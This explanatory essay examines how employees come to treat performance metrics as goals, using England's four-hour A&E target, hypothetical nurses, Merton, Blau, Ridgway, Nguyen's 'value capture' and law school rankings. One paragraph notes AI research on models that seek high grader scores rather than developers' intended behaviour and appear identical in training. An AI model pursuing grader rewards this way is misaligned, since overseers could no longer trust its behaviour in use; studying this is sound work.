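# Employees who come to treat performance metrics as the goal itself

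## What does it mean for a metric to become the goal?

A performance metric is a number that an organisation uses to stand for something it wants but cannot easily measure. Hospitals use waiting times to stand for good care, and police forces use recorded crimes to stand for safety. Some employees use these numbers as information, some manipulate them for pay or to keep out of trouble, and some come to treat them as the goal of their work. Scholars have several names for this last response. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote of goal displacement, in which a means, such as a rule, becomes an end in itself. Researchers who run experiments on managers speak of surrogation, or acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases in which an institution's simplified version of a person's values takes over that person's reasoning.

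England's hospital emergency departments (A&E) show how the parts fit together. Since January 2005 they have worked to a four-hour target. The clock starts when a patient arrives and stops when staff discharge the patient, admit them to a ward or transfer them elsewhere. *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the formal standard as 95% of patients within four hours. The National Health Service (NHS) last met that standard in 2013-14. It reached 74.9% in 2025-26 and is now working towards an interim 85% by 2028-29.

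For *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* (2014), Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed 28 staff, mostly nurses, in one large inner-city emergency department. The department's computer screen listed every current patient. A column in the middle was coloured green, amber or red according to how close each patient was to breaching the four-hour target. When a patient came near the limit, the nurse coordinating the shift rang the bed manager or chased the specialist whose opinion was needed. If the specialist still did not come, the nurse recorded that as the reason for the breach. Staff discussed the breaches at a weekly meeting.

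The purpose of such a department is to treat patients well. The metric is the percentage of patients who leave within four hours. The target is the level staff have to reach, such as 95%. The reward is whatever follows from reaching or missing the target, whether money, praise, promotion or blame. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) reports that the trusts that run hospitals could each receive a share of £80 million for their results in March 2026. One way to qualify was to get 90% of patients through the major emergency department in four hours while keeping 12-hour waits under 5%. That money goes to the trust, and an individual nurse is more likely to feel the target as pressure from above.

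The metric and its purpose overlap a good deal, but not completely. The percentage counts each attendance once, whether the patient has a sprained ankle or a stroke, so a department can raise it by moving the least ill patients through quickly. Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* reports this complaint from emergency doctors. The article is about Homerton, a London hospital that got 81.7% of its patients through in time in 2025/26, above the national interim level of 78%.

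### Four nurses and one target

Four hypothetical nurses coordinate shifts in a department like this, and all of them get their patients out within four hours.

Anna wants her patients well looked after and uses the number as a guide. When a row turns amber, she asks why that person is still waiting. Ben also wants his patients well looked after, but he believes that fast care is good care, so he assumes that a patient who leaves in time has been treated well. Carol wants the number met. She knows that speed and care are different, yet a breach bothers her even when the patient did well and nobody will ever mention it. Dan wants his bonus or fears losing his job, and he would stop looking at the column if the hospital dropped the target.

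On an ordinary Tuesday, a woman with stomach pain has been in the department for three hours and twenty minutes. Her blood results are back, but the surgeon has not come. Anna would ring the surgeon because the woman needs one. Ben would ring because he believes her care is getting worse by the minute. Carol would ring because the row is about to turn red, and Dan because red rows come up at the weekly meeting. The surgeon arrives and admits the woman, and the clock stops at three hours fifty. Nobody could tell from a full log of the calls and times which nurse was on duty. On most days the same action helps the patient, improves the percentage and keeps the nurse out of trouble, so a nurse's motive can stay hidden for years, possibly even from the nurse.

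AI researchers are interested in the distinction because models with different motives can behave alike in training but very differently once people use them, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues observe that a model that pursues high scores from its grader (the automated process that evaluates its outputs) behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

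The nurses respond differently on a harder day. One clinician whom Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed described pressure on the nurse in charge to move patients who needed to stay in the department because they were unstable. Anna keeps such a patient and accepts the breach. Ben moves him and thinks he has done the patient a favour. Carol is tempted to move him even though she can see that he should stay. Dan moves him if somebody is going to count the breach, or leaves him where he is and types in an earlier departure time. Dan's behaviour is cynical gaming, which means raising the reported metric for reward, or to avoid blame, while knowing that this does not serve the purpose. On the Tuesday he was doing useful work for a selfish reason, which is not gaming. A false departure time would satisfy Dan, but it might not satisfy Carol if she has come to care about patients really leaving within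 four hours and not just about the recorded figure.

Something like Dan's pattern appears in the figures for whole trusts. NHS England, which oversees the trusts, ran a similar scheme in March 2025 with £150 million of capital funding. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025) found that several trusts from the lower end of the rankings improved sharply, one of them by more than 20 percentage points between February and March. These trusts were the most likely to fall steeply once they had secured the money. The money plainly affected the figures, but it is harder to say what the nurses wanted, since a department full of nurses like Anna could also have one exceptional month and then be unable to sustain it.

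Someone who bends care towards a target does not necessarily adopt it as their goal. For *Austerity measures and the transforming role of A&E professionals*, Kerasidou and Kingori (2019) interviewed sixteen emergency doctors and nurses in 2017. One doctor described planning to send a low-risk patient home in a special collar, to come back the next day for a neck scan, because getting the scan that night would have been very difficult. The doctor was uncomfortable about making decisions "weighted on flow rather than clinical care". Another doctor called the target "just a measure of time", and a nurse talked of having to "nurse the target" instead of the patient. They acted on the target but resented it, and their discomfort is fairly good evidence that they still saw it as separate from the purpose of their work.

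### Mistaken belief and changed value

Ben and Carol are the two sincere adopters, meaning that they treat the metric as the goal itself and not only as a way to earn the reward attached to it. Ben does so because he believes the metric is the purpose, or close to it. Carol does so because she values the metric for its own sake, whatever she believes about its connection with care.

Ben's belief is reasonable. The National Audit Office cites an official analysis in which people who waited 12 hours or more in A&E were twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as people who waited two hours. It also cites an estimate of one extra death for every 72 patients who spend between eight and 12 hours there. Almost all the staff Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed said they would not want to go back to the time before the target, when some patients waited two days to get to a ward.

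But the mortality figures concern very long waits, and they are correlations, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of patient who wait longest. They do not show that a patient who leaves after three hours fifty-five has had better care than one who leaves after four hours twenty. The doctor who called the target a measure of time told Kerasidou and Kingori that the opposite could be true, because people who stay longer might get more treatment and more of the staff's attention. Ben has moved from the well-supported claim that long waits are dangerous to the different claim that meeting the target means the care was good.

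Because Ben has made a claim about the world, evidence can correct him. Suppose a colleague shows him records in which patients moved in the last ten minutes before the limit did worse than similar patients who stayed a little longer. Ben now has a reason to change what he does, because he wanted good care all along. Carol can accept the same records and still want the column green, since they contradict nothing she believes. Reading them might lead her to reconsider what she cares about, and people do sometimes change their values that way, but she can keep her values without making a factual mistake.

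In practice, Ben may also be hard to correct. The National Audit Office found that NHS England does not collect the national data it would need to routinely assess how well patients progress through hospital. The national survey of A&E patients takes place every two years. Organisations turn to a metric because the purpose is hard to measure, and the same difficulty leaves people like Ben without the evidence that would correct them. They might therefore stay mistaken for a whole career, even though that evidence could change their minds quickly.

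Real people will often be harder to classify than Ben and Carol. Someone who believed for ten years that the green column meant good care may go on liking it after learning otherwise. Vezyridis and Timmons concluded that staff gradually "started internalising the values and outcomes of accountability", which could describe either nurse, and their interviews do not settle which. Some of the same staff complained that the work had come to feel like a conveyor belt, which suggests that they had not fully embraced the target.

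### Goodhart's law, narrow attention and metric fixation

People often discuss cases like these under Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits that wording to a 1997 publication by Strathern. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and his own version, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), was that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. As the newsletter essay *goodhart as epistemologist* explains, Britain's money supply had kept a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity until policymakers tried to steer prices and activity by targeting the money supply. Goodhart's law describes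 what happens to the measure and does not cover what anybody wants.

The simplest mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant describe makes this clear. Write the metric as the true goal plus random error:

M = G + noise

Selecting the cases that score highest on a metric selects for good luck as well as high quality. If quality and luck both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount across departments, a department that scores ten points above average on the metric will typically be only five points above average in quality. This gap appears even when nobody has cheated or confused the metric with the goal.

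Other mechanisms on their list also work without a bad motive. A relationship may hold in the usual range and fail at the extremes. For example, cutting waits from twelve hours to four may help patients, while cutting them from four to one does not. Or the manager's own intervention may break the link between metric and goal. Only the mechanism they call adversarial requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the metric, and even that label fits both Carol, who wants the number, and Dan, who wants the bonus. Later mathematical work also describes the effect without relying on motive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how the effect depends on the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric, especially on how often extreme gaps between them occur. Goodhart's law can therefore operate in a department with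 no adopters, so seeing it operate is not evidence that a department has any.

Ordinary narrow attention is easier to confuse with sincere adoption because the two look similar from the outside. A nurse with six amber rows on the screen may forget to ask an elderly man whether he is in pain. In *A Mertonian Toolkit*, the historian Jerry Muller recalls Merton's phrase for this tendency, the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which an urgent aim crowds out thought about anything more remote. The nurse has not changed her mind about what matters, so if a colleague mentions the man's pain, she will be sorry and go to him. A reminder is enough for her, whereas Ben would need evidence and Carol might need something else.

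Muller is better known for another idea, "metric fixation", which he sets out in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He defines it through three beliefs:

- that it is possible and desirable to replace judgment, which people acquire through "personal experience and talent", with "numerical indicators of comparative performance based upon standardized data";
- that making these metrics public "assures that institutions are actually carrying out their purposes";
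- that the best way to motivate people in an organisation is by "attaching rewards and penalties to their measured performance", in money or in reputation.

Metric fixation is "the persistence of these beliefs despite their unintended negative consequences" in practice. Muller does not object to measurement as such. In an article adapted from the book (2018), he distinguishes practitioners who use data to improve their own work, much as Anna does, from managers who use it to reward and punish.

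Metric fixation in this sense is a belief about how to manage. A hospital director can hold all three beliefs and care only about patients, because she thinks publishing and rewarding the numbers will improve their care. Carol may have no opinion on how anyone should run a hospital. The belief about publication is close to Ben's, since anyone who holds it takes good figures as assurance that the institution is doing its job, and a director who holds it could easily come to share Ben's position. But the staff in Muller's book mostly behave like Dan or like the unhappy doctors in the interviews. They manipulate the indicators, or they resent goals that conflict with their professional judgment. Muller sums up the lesson of Goodhart's law and its relatives as "anything that can be measured and rewarded will be gamed", and people who game a number generally know that it is not the goal.

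## How do rules and numbers become ends inside a bureaucracy?

Merton, by contrast, wanted to explain why some officials seem to have forgotten the goal, or no longer act on it. He set out his explanation in a 1940 essay, which he reprinted with slight changes in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). The essay is about rules, but much of its argument also applies to numbers.

Merton started from the sociologist Max Weber's classic account of bureaucracy, in which an office hires people for their technical qualifications, gives each a fixed area of authority and has them decide every case under general written rules. Officials can expect to keep their jobs for life, with pensions and rising salaries. These arrangements make the work fast, precise and predictable. Merton accepted this but thought Weber had looked almost entirely at what such an organisation achieves, so he asked what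 the same features prevent it from doing.

The sociologist Robert Merton borrowed the term "trained incapacity" from the economist Thorstein Veblen to describe skills that turn into blind spots. He illustrated it with an example from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which chickens learn to come for food when a bell rings. When the same bell is later used to call them to slaughter, they come because they have learned to.

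### How attachment moves from the aim to the rule

Merton's argument runs as follows, with a benefits office as the example:

1. The organisation needs reliable conduct. A claimant should get the same decision from any clerk.
2. Discipline of this kind works only if strong feelings support it, so the organisation instils devotion to duty, a keen sense of the limits of one's authority and a habit of working methodically.
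3. These feelings are often stronger than the work strictly needs. Merton compares the surplus to the margin of safety that an engineer allows in the supports of a bridge.
4. The feelings move from the aims of the organisation to the details of behaviour that the rules require. The clerk now treats the rules as absolute and has stopped thinking of them as serving a purpose.
5. The clerk then handles badly any case that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

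Merton calls the fourth step the displacement of goals. He argues that the same features that make an office efficient in general make it fail in particular cases. A clerk who treats the rules as ends may still do excellent work on ordinary days. Merton adds that officials seldom fully see the problem while the rules still mean to them what they always have.

His main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927, Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. He then went to Antarctica with Byrd on a ship flying the American flag and lived at the expedition's base, Little America. The naturalisation bureau held that he had been out of the country and could not have his citizenship papers. It would not assume that Little America was American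 soil because it had no authority to rule on that international question.

The decision is weak evidence of what the officials cared about, even though it looks absurd. An official who kept the purpose of the residence rule in mind might still have thought that a naturalisation clerk should not settle territorial claims in Antarctica. Another might have refused for fear of a reprimand. Merton quotes a report of the ruling but has no account from the officials who made it.

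The bridge comparison also doesn't fully support the fourth step. A margin of safety explains why a clerk might feel more strongly than the job requires, but not why the feeling should shift from the aims to the rules. A plausible reason is that the clerk sees the rules all day, while the aims are distant and rarely come up. Merton himself attributes the shift to several features of bureaucratic life that give the rules a significance of their own.

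### Careers, colleagues and pride

The first of these features is the career. Promotion by seniority, pensions and salary increments encourage officials to conform, and Merton thinks that officials largely adapt their "thoughts, feelings and actions" to the career ahead of them. These incentives also make them timid and overly concerned with the rules. In Merton's account, then, rewards can lead officials to value the rules sincerely. A clerk might begin by following a rule to protect her pension and, twenty years later, be upset to see anyone break it. So even if an organisation rewards conformity, that doesn't show that its staff conform only for the reward.

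Solidarity among colleagues also helps turn rules into ends. Officials who rise by seniority have little reason to compete, and they come to feel that they share a common fate. Merton reports that they may use this unity to defend themselves against an elected superior, by withholding information until he makes a mistake or by sending him more documents than he can read or sign. This example fits his theory rather badly, because the officials are cynically using procedure as a means of protecting themselves.

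Merton thought vested interests were one reason officials resist change, but that it was "much too facile and partly erroneous" to treat them as the only reason. He suggested that pride of craft was perhaps more important, because people identify with their way of working and resent changes that others impose. Even pickpockets, he noted, delight in mastering a theft from the left front trouser pocket, which brings prestige despite the risk.

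Some rules also acquire moral force, a process Merton calls sanctification. The organisation introduces a rule for a technical reason, such as speeding up the work. Officials become emotionally attached to the rule and to the authority it gives them, and eventually they see breaking it as wrong in itself as well as inefficient. Merton finds similar feelings among officials when a colleague treats somebody as a friend instead of as a case. They indignantly call it favouritism or nepotism, though on Merton's account they are not calculating what the organisation needs. Their indignation is better evidence of sincere attachment than the Balchen ruling, since a person who followed the rule only for pay would have little reason to feel it.

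### The ritualist

Two years before his essay on bureaucracy, Merton described a related figure, the ritualist, in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938). The paper is mainly about crime, especially why a society that prizes wealth so highly produces so much fraud. Merton classified people by whether they accept their culture's goals and its approved means of reaching them. Conformists accept both. Innovators keep the goal but abandon the approved means, as when someone commits fraud to get rich. Ritualists keep to the approved means after they have dropped the goal. Merton also describes whole groups in which "the original purposes are forgotten" and people cling to the prescribed conduct almost obsessively, and he gives the bureaucrat as an example.

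Dan, the nurse who enters a false departure time to protect his bonus, resembles Merton's innovator because he wants success and does not mind how he gets it. Carol, who wants the column green for its own sake, is closer to the ritualist.

Merton's two accounts, however, give different reasons for becoming a ritualist. In the 1938 account, the ritualist gives up the goal because it seems out of reach, but he has absorbed the approved ways of behaving too thoroughly to break them. In the 1940 account, ordinary training and a steady career are enough to make an official a ritualist, even if he has not failed at anything. The cause affects what might help. A nurse who gave up on good care and settled for hitting the target because there were never enough beds might return to her old aim if the hospital opened another ward. More beds would do less for a nurse who became attached to the target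 through twenty years of routine.

In a footnote, Merton observes that ritualists may have a "mythology" that makes their actions still look like means to something. He thinks ritual has gone furthest when people no longer bother with such justifications. Ben has such a belief and Carol needs none, but Merton treats the belief as a cover and thinks the real pressure comes from the ritual. If Merton is right about Ben, a colleague who disproves Ben's belief will hear a new justification and see no change in what Ben does.

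Merton also warns that his categories describe how people act in particular roles, not their whole personalities. The same person can be a ritualist at the office and relaxed about rules at home.

### Blau's employment agency

A rule prescribes what an official must do, whereas a performance statistic records what the official has achieved and leaves the method more open. The sociologist Peter Blau studied the effects of such statistics in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), a book about two government agencies. One was an employment agency, where interviewers tried to find work for job-seekers. Calhoun and Scott's *Peter Blau's sociological structuralism* lists Merton among Blau's influences.

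According to Blau's summary in *Formal Organization* (1957), interviewers became more productive and got on better with their supervisors once the agency began to judge them by statistical records of their performance. A supervisor with good figures had less need to keep checking on people and could wait for them to come for advice. Across the two agencies, the more a supervisor relied on the records in evaluating staff, the larger the share of conversations that the staff started. Interviewers might have resented a supervisor's criticism as a matter of opinion, but when it was based on the figures, the supervisor seemed to be offering help "to make a better record". This is one way a number can become a shared aim without anyone deciding that it should.

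The records also led interviewers to treat clients more impartially. To make as many placements as possible, they ignored anything irrelevant to a placement, including whether they liked the client. Some clients objected, and the interviewers dealt with the strain by complaining and joking about clients among themselves, which made it easier to stay detached the next time. The metric may have done more to make treatment impartial than an instruction to be fair would have. Merton, by contrast, had described impersonal treatment mainly as a source of conflict with the public.

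But the records also made interviewers compete, and the competition interfered with the agency's work. Blau found that competitive interviewers produced more than their colleagues, while groups in which competitiveness was common produced less. Both can happen when an interviewer keeps a vacancy to herself in the hope that a suitable client will come to her desk. She may gain a placement, but if the right client sits down at the next desk, the job stays empty.

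Some invented figures show how this could add up. In a cooperative office, a competitive interviewer makes 60 placements a month and each of the others makes 50. In a competitive office, where everyone hides vacancies, the figures fall to 40 and 30. Each office has ten interviewers. If the cooperative office has two competitive people, its total is

(2 × 60) + (8 × 50) = 520.

If the competitive office has eight, its total is

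(8 × 40) + (2 × 30) = 380.

In either office, an employee makes ten more placements by being competitive, but the competitive office finds work for 140 fewer people than the other. A manager who looked only at individual records would praise the employees whose behaviour was lowering the total.

An interviewer who mainly wanted to get people into work would have reason to share her vacancies. Blau's finding therefore suggests that some interviewers were pursuing their own figures at the expense of the agency's purpose, but it does not show why. They might have worried about a bad evaluation, enjoyed beating their colleagues or come to think that a high personal count meant good work. Blau was not trying to settle this. He wrote that a student of organisations is concerned with how organisational conditions affect conduct, and he used psychology only to explain the link. His study is good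 evidence that numbers redirect work, but much weaker evidence that people adopt them as goals.

### One measure, several measures and a combined score

Some organisations have responded to such problems by looking for a better measure or using more of them. *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway, reviewed their experience and found problems with every type of measure. The accounting professor James R. Martin has summarised the cases.

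Several of Ridgway's cases involved a single measure. One public employment service judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held quick interviews and placed very few applicants. Austin (1996) remarks of Blau's interviewers, in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, that talking to job-seekers achieves nothing if nobody contacts employers. Counting placements is clearly better, but Blau's competitive groups show that it does not remove the problem. In another of Ridgway's cases, a law enforcement agency required its investigators to complete eight cases a month. Towards the end of each month they picked easy ones, while more urgent and difficult cases waited. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs.

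Using several measures covers more of the job, but each worker must then decide how much of one to give up for another. An interviewer with separate figures for speed, placements and client satisfaction still has to judge whether to spend ten more minutes with a client. She cannot decide from the figures alone and needs some idea of what the agency is for, so having separate measures might even help her keep that purpose in mind.

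A composite measure settles the trade-off between an employee's figures by weighting each one and adding them up. Neglecting one part of the job then lowers her overall score, so she is less tempted to do it. But the weights can be wrong. If a placement earns three points and an interview earns one, an interviewer who can hold four interviews in the time it takes to make a placement scores higher by placing nobody. Ridgway's main case was a composite measure that the US Air Force used, which led to tension, low morale, hostility between crews, and conflicts of role and value. People who feel a conflict of values have kept at least some of their old ones, so this case suggests that the crews did not fully adopt the score as their goal.

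Most of Ridgway's examples could come from staff who were deliberately working to the measure. An investigator who saves the easy cases for the last week of the month is plainly thinking about the quota. A passage near the end of his article, which Austin quotes, is more relevant to staff who sincerely adopt a measure as their goal. Ridgway thought that staff treat measures as "definitions of the important aspects of that job", even when managers introduced them only to gather information.

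Austin attributes this largely to employees' prudence. He distinguishes measures that managers use to motivate people from those they use only to learn how the work is going, but notes that the same figure can serve either purpose. Managers may promise not to judge anybody by a figure, but staff cannot be sure that the promise will last, so they prepare for it to be broken. Austin jokes that an organisation's figures are like the instruments in an aeroplane run by gremlins, who control what the pilot sees because they fear being replaced.

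Ridgway's remark could also mean that employees learn from the metrics what their job is. A new interviewer doesn't yet know what good work looks like, and the columns on the monthly report are among the clearest descriptions of it she gets. She may sincerely conclude that the things they count are the things that matter. An employee can become like Ben this way without being threatened, and without spending decades in the job as Merton's official has. Psychologists have studied a related habit, attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a harder one.

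### How well the account holds up

Merton illustrated his argument with examples, but he did not compare offices with strict and loose rules, or follow new recruits to see whether their attachment shifted from aims to procedures. Blau collected systematic evidence, but from only two agencies, and he acknowledged that a study of one or two organisations cannot support general claims about organisations. Ridgway concluded that the effects of performance measures on motivation and behaviour were poorly understood and needed more research.

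The sociologist Melvin Kohn later tested part of this account in *Bureaucratic Man* (1971), using interviews with about 3,000 American men. He classed an employer as more bureaucratic if it had more levels of supervision. Men who worked in bureaucracies were slightly more intellectually flexible, more open to new experience and more self-directed in their values than other men. Kohn traced most of the difference to their working conditions, notably greater job protection, somewhat higher pay and more complex work. This counts against the popular idea that bureaucracy produces rigid people. It also raises a problem for Merton's view of secure careers, since a person who cannot easily lose his job may feel freer to use his judgment. But Kohn measured general traits, and someone with a flexible mind can still apply rules rigidly at work, which is consistent with Merton's remark about roles.

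Merton's theory also fits some workplaces better than others. His officials expect to stay for life, rise by seniority and seldom compete with one another. An agency nurse who works in a different hospital every week, or a contractor on a six-month project, has no such career and little time to develop pride in local procedures. Blau's interviewers worked under records that encouraged competition, which removes the solidarity Merton describes. If people in jobs like these come to value a metric for its own sake, the cause must act faster than a lifetime of conformity. Psychologists' research on internalisation, the process of adopting an outside standard as one's own, is a more promising place to look for that cause.

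Blau noted that judging people by results creates anxieties that interfere with making decisions. An anxious clerk may follow every rule to the letter, just as one who reveres the rules would. Merton's theory predicts that the devoted clerk will keep doing so after the threat of punishment is gone, whereas the anxious one should relax. Neither Merton nor Blau reports testing this.

Later researchers have sometimes used Merton's term for different behaviour. In *Goal Displacement: Assessing the Motivation for Organizational Cheating* (2000), the political scientists John Bohte and Kenneth Meier studied Texas schools that exempted pupils from standardised tests, which can raise a school's results without teaching anybody more. A head teacher who does this to raise results has displaced the goal only in the sense that her effort now goes into the score. She may know that the pupils have learned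 nothing extra, and in Merton's 1938 classification she would be an innovator.

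## Why would someone take a metric on as a personal value?

Merton's officials became attached to rules over a whole career, but people can also become attached to a number that their careers do not depend on. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than their other reasons, such as friendship, which they had no device to measure.

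### The conditions for value capture

Nguyen's name for what happened to John and Shelley is value capture, and he gives three conditions for it:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value. It is usually simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

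Ellen, a hypothetical hospital manager, took her job because she wanted ill and frightened people to be looked after properly, though she would find it hard to say exactly what that involves. The hospital gives her a metric, the four-hour percentage. If, five years later, she decides whom to hire, what to buy and whether she has had a good week by that figure alone, she meets all three conditions. She does not meet them if the percentage is one consideration among several, or if she has adapted it, for example by deciding that a long wait matters much more for a frail patient than for someone with a sprained ankle.

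Nguyen also leaves out people who use a number as a proxy and remain willing to revise it. Someone who feels stiff and clumsy after too much time at a laptop may want to be healthier, but that is too vague to act on every day, so he aims at a step count. After a few months he asks whether his body feels any better, and he keeps, changes or drops the step goal accordingly. On a given afternoon he may try just as hard as John to reach his number, but unlike John, he sometimes judges the number by what he wanted from it. Anna uses the four-hour target in this way. People can stop making this check without noticing. Nguyen has heard many say that they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten about that larger goal.

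Sometimes the metric replaces the original value, as when someone enters a career for joy and ends up caring only about money. Nguyen suspects that another form, which he calls application capture, is just as common. An academic may still sincerely say she cares about truth and understanding, but she looks up an article's citations whenever she wants to know whether it succeeded. Ben, who mistakes a timely departure for good care, is close to this form, which overlaps with surrogation. Carol is harder to place because she knows that a green column differs from good care. Whether Nguyen would count her depends on how often she puts the column first.

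The first condition covers newcomers whose values are still forming, but a defender of metrics could object that newcomers need a simple standard to start from. Nguyen agrees that people often need help to see what is worthwhile in an activity. A friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and he then spent years finding out what moved him in it. He does not count this as capture, because he adapted what he had borrowed. By the same reasoning, a trainee nurse who learns from the four-hour target that long waits are dangerous is not captured if her idea of good care keeps developing. But a friend can point out subtler things as the learner improves, while the target is the same in a nurse's tenth year as in her first week.

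### Why a clear number wins

Suppose Ellen has money for either an extra nurse at the front desk or a quiet room for relatives. She can estimate how the nurse would affect the four-hour percentage. She suspects that families who receive terrible news in a corridor badly need the room, but she can't work out how much good it would do. She could finish thinking about the nurse in a morning and still be undecided about the room weeks later. Nguyen has seen committees whose members all agree that they care most about something like fostering curiosity, but who end up basing their daily decisions on whatever clear metrics are available.

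Nguyen also suggests that people trust numbers because they find them easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people accept a claim more readily when it is familiar or appears in a more legible font, though neither bears on whether it is true. Nguyen extends this finding to metrics because numbers are extremely familiar. This extension is a conjecture, and it probably applies better to a single percentage than to a page of statistics.

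A number is also easy to defend to other people. Nguyen takes his explanation from the historian Theodore Porter, who compared two old measures of land. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere. It is a poorer guide to what the land is worth to a family, but an official in a distant capital can use it. The four-hour percentage resembles the acre. Ellen can justify the extra nurse to her board in one sentence, while the case for the quiet room depends on things she has seen and the board has not. If the board members have also adopted the percentage, she will hardly need to argue for the nurse.

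Finally, a number gives people a feeling of progress. Players in a game know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it, which Nguyen describes as a relief from the complexity of ordinary values. A metric can bring some of that relief to work. If the figure rises from 74% to 76%, Ellen can go home on Friday feeling that she has achieved something. Dan, who types in false departure times, can collect the bonus but doesn't get this feeling, because it depends on caring about the figure.

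Nguyen borrows an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. Its committee issued the ranking with a long report explaining that a single score was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen concludes that the index captured whole governments, but the motive could have been embarrassment. A minister who dreads headlines about a fall in the rankings will try to prevent the fall without changing her mind about what makes a country good to live in.

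### Law schools and their rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings. They began their research in 2003 (Obermann Center, 2013) and conducted more than 200 interviews with admissions officers, deans and others, according to Higher Ed Dive. They also studied online discussions among people choosing a law school.

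Nguyen reports that schools pursued different missions before the rankings. Some trained academic researchers, others prepared students for corporate work, and others served poor communities nearby. Most of this did not count in the ranking formula, so a school that stuck to an unusual mission dropped in the rankings, and donations and student interest then fell sharply. Most schools eventually gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

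Sauder told the Obermann Center that the U.S. News law school rankings started in the 1980s but that schools did not really take them seriously until the mid-1990s. Even then many staff disliked them, as one can guess from the title of Farrell's interview with Espeland and Sauder, *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*. In an earlier article, the two sociologists quote an administrator who said that the rankings were always at the back of people's minds and that the school had to ask how every decision would affect its rank.

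That remark shows how much attention the rankings received, but not that anybody's values had changed. Much of what the staff did looks like compliance. Higher Ed Dive reports that the pressure to climb came from deans, university presidents and trustees. Admissions offices put scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, above everything else in an application. Those scores made up 12.5% of a school's rank and affected another 25% through peer assessment. The policy reduced black and Latino enrolment and moved financial aid towards wealthier applicants. An admissions officer could follow the policy because the dean was watching, and still think it was a bad way to choose future lawyers.

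Sauder and Espeland nevertheless believe that some staff internalised the pressure. *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009) attributes this partly to anxiety and partly to the allure that rankings have for the administrators who try to manipulate them. An administrator might start out manipulating the rankings cynically, spend her days thinking about the school's position and end up delighted when it rises. Sauder and Espeland argue that even resistance encourages internalisation. A dean who complains that his school should be 30th and not 45th has to learn the formula and argue in its terms, and he has already conceded that the difference matters.

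Nguyen finds the clearest evidence of changed values among the students. He accepts that perverse incentives could explain what the schools did, since administrators had to follow the rankings whatever they personally valued. (Later in the paper he lists universities that chase rankings as examples of capture, but a university can chase rankings even if everyone who works there hates it.) But most of the prospective students seemed to Espeland and Sauder to care directly about the rankings. These students assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the list showed which school was best.

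The evidence about students is suggestive, but employers also care about rankings, so a student with no interest in prestige could sensibly pick the higher-ranked school. AAUP's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, a law professor's review of the book, notes that the rankings leave out teaching quality, the accessibility of teachers, class size and tuition fees, all of which students named as among the most important influences on their choice. Students who named these factors but then simply followed the rankings would be good examples of application capture, while any who chose by these factors were not captured at all. Espeland and Sauder also started interviewing long after the rankings appeared, so they had to rely on people's memories of what staff had cared about beforehand.

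### Between pressure and conviction

An administrator who hates the rankings may still feel sick when her school drops five places. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, has a place for people like her. Deci and Ryan distinguish four ways of acting on a standard that comes from outside:

- **External regulation:** the person acts to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. Ellen chases the four-hour target because her contract depends on it.
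- **Introjection:** the person has taken in the demand without fully accepting it and enforces it on herself through guilt, shame or pride. Ellen chases the target because she would feel like a failure if she missed it.
- **Identification:** the person consciously accepts the goal as important. Ellen chases the target because she has thought about waiting times and believes that they matter.
- **Integration:** the person has also brought the goal into line with her other values. Ellen knows how much the target matters compared with dignity, safety and her staff's health, and when it should give way.

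The scale runs from control by others to self-direction. A person can start at any point on it or move backwards, and Deci and Ryan do not claim that everyone passes through the four in order.

Suppose Ellen's hospital misses the target in January because of a flu outbreak. The chief executive tells her not to worry, and no patient comes to harm, but she lies awake that night feeling ashamed. This is most likely introjection, because nobody is threatening her and she is punishing herself. It would be closer to external regulation if her real worry were what the chief executive privately thought. If she were ashamed because she believed patients had suffered, she would be reacting to a failure of care that she had merely learned about from the missed target.

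Introjection falls between sincere adoption and cynical gaming. Ellen is not after money or safety, and a false figure would probably not comfort her. But she may not believe in the target either, and might be glad if somebody abolished it. Carol could be in the same position. She is a sincere adopter if she cares about the number itself, but less clearly one if she mainly wants to stop feeling bad.

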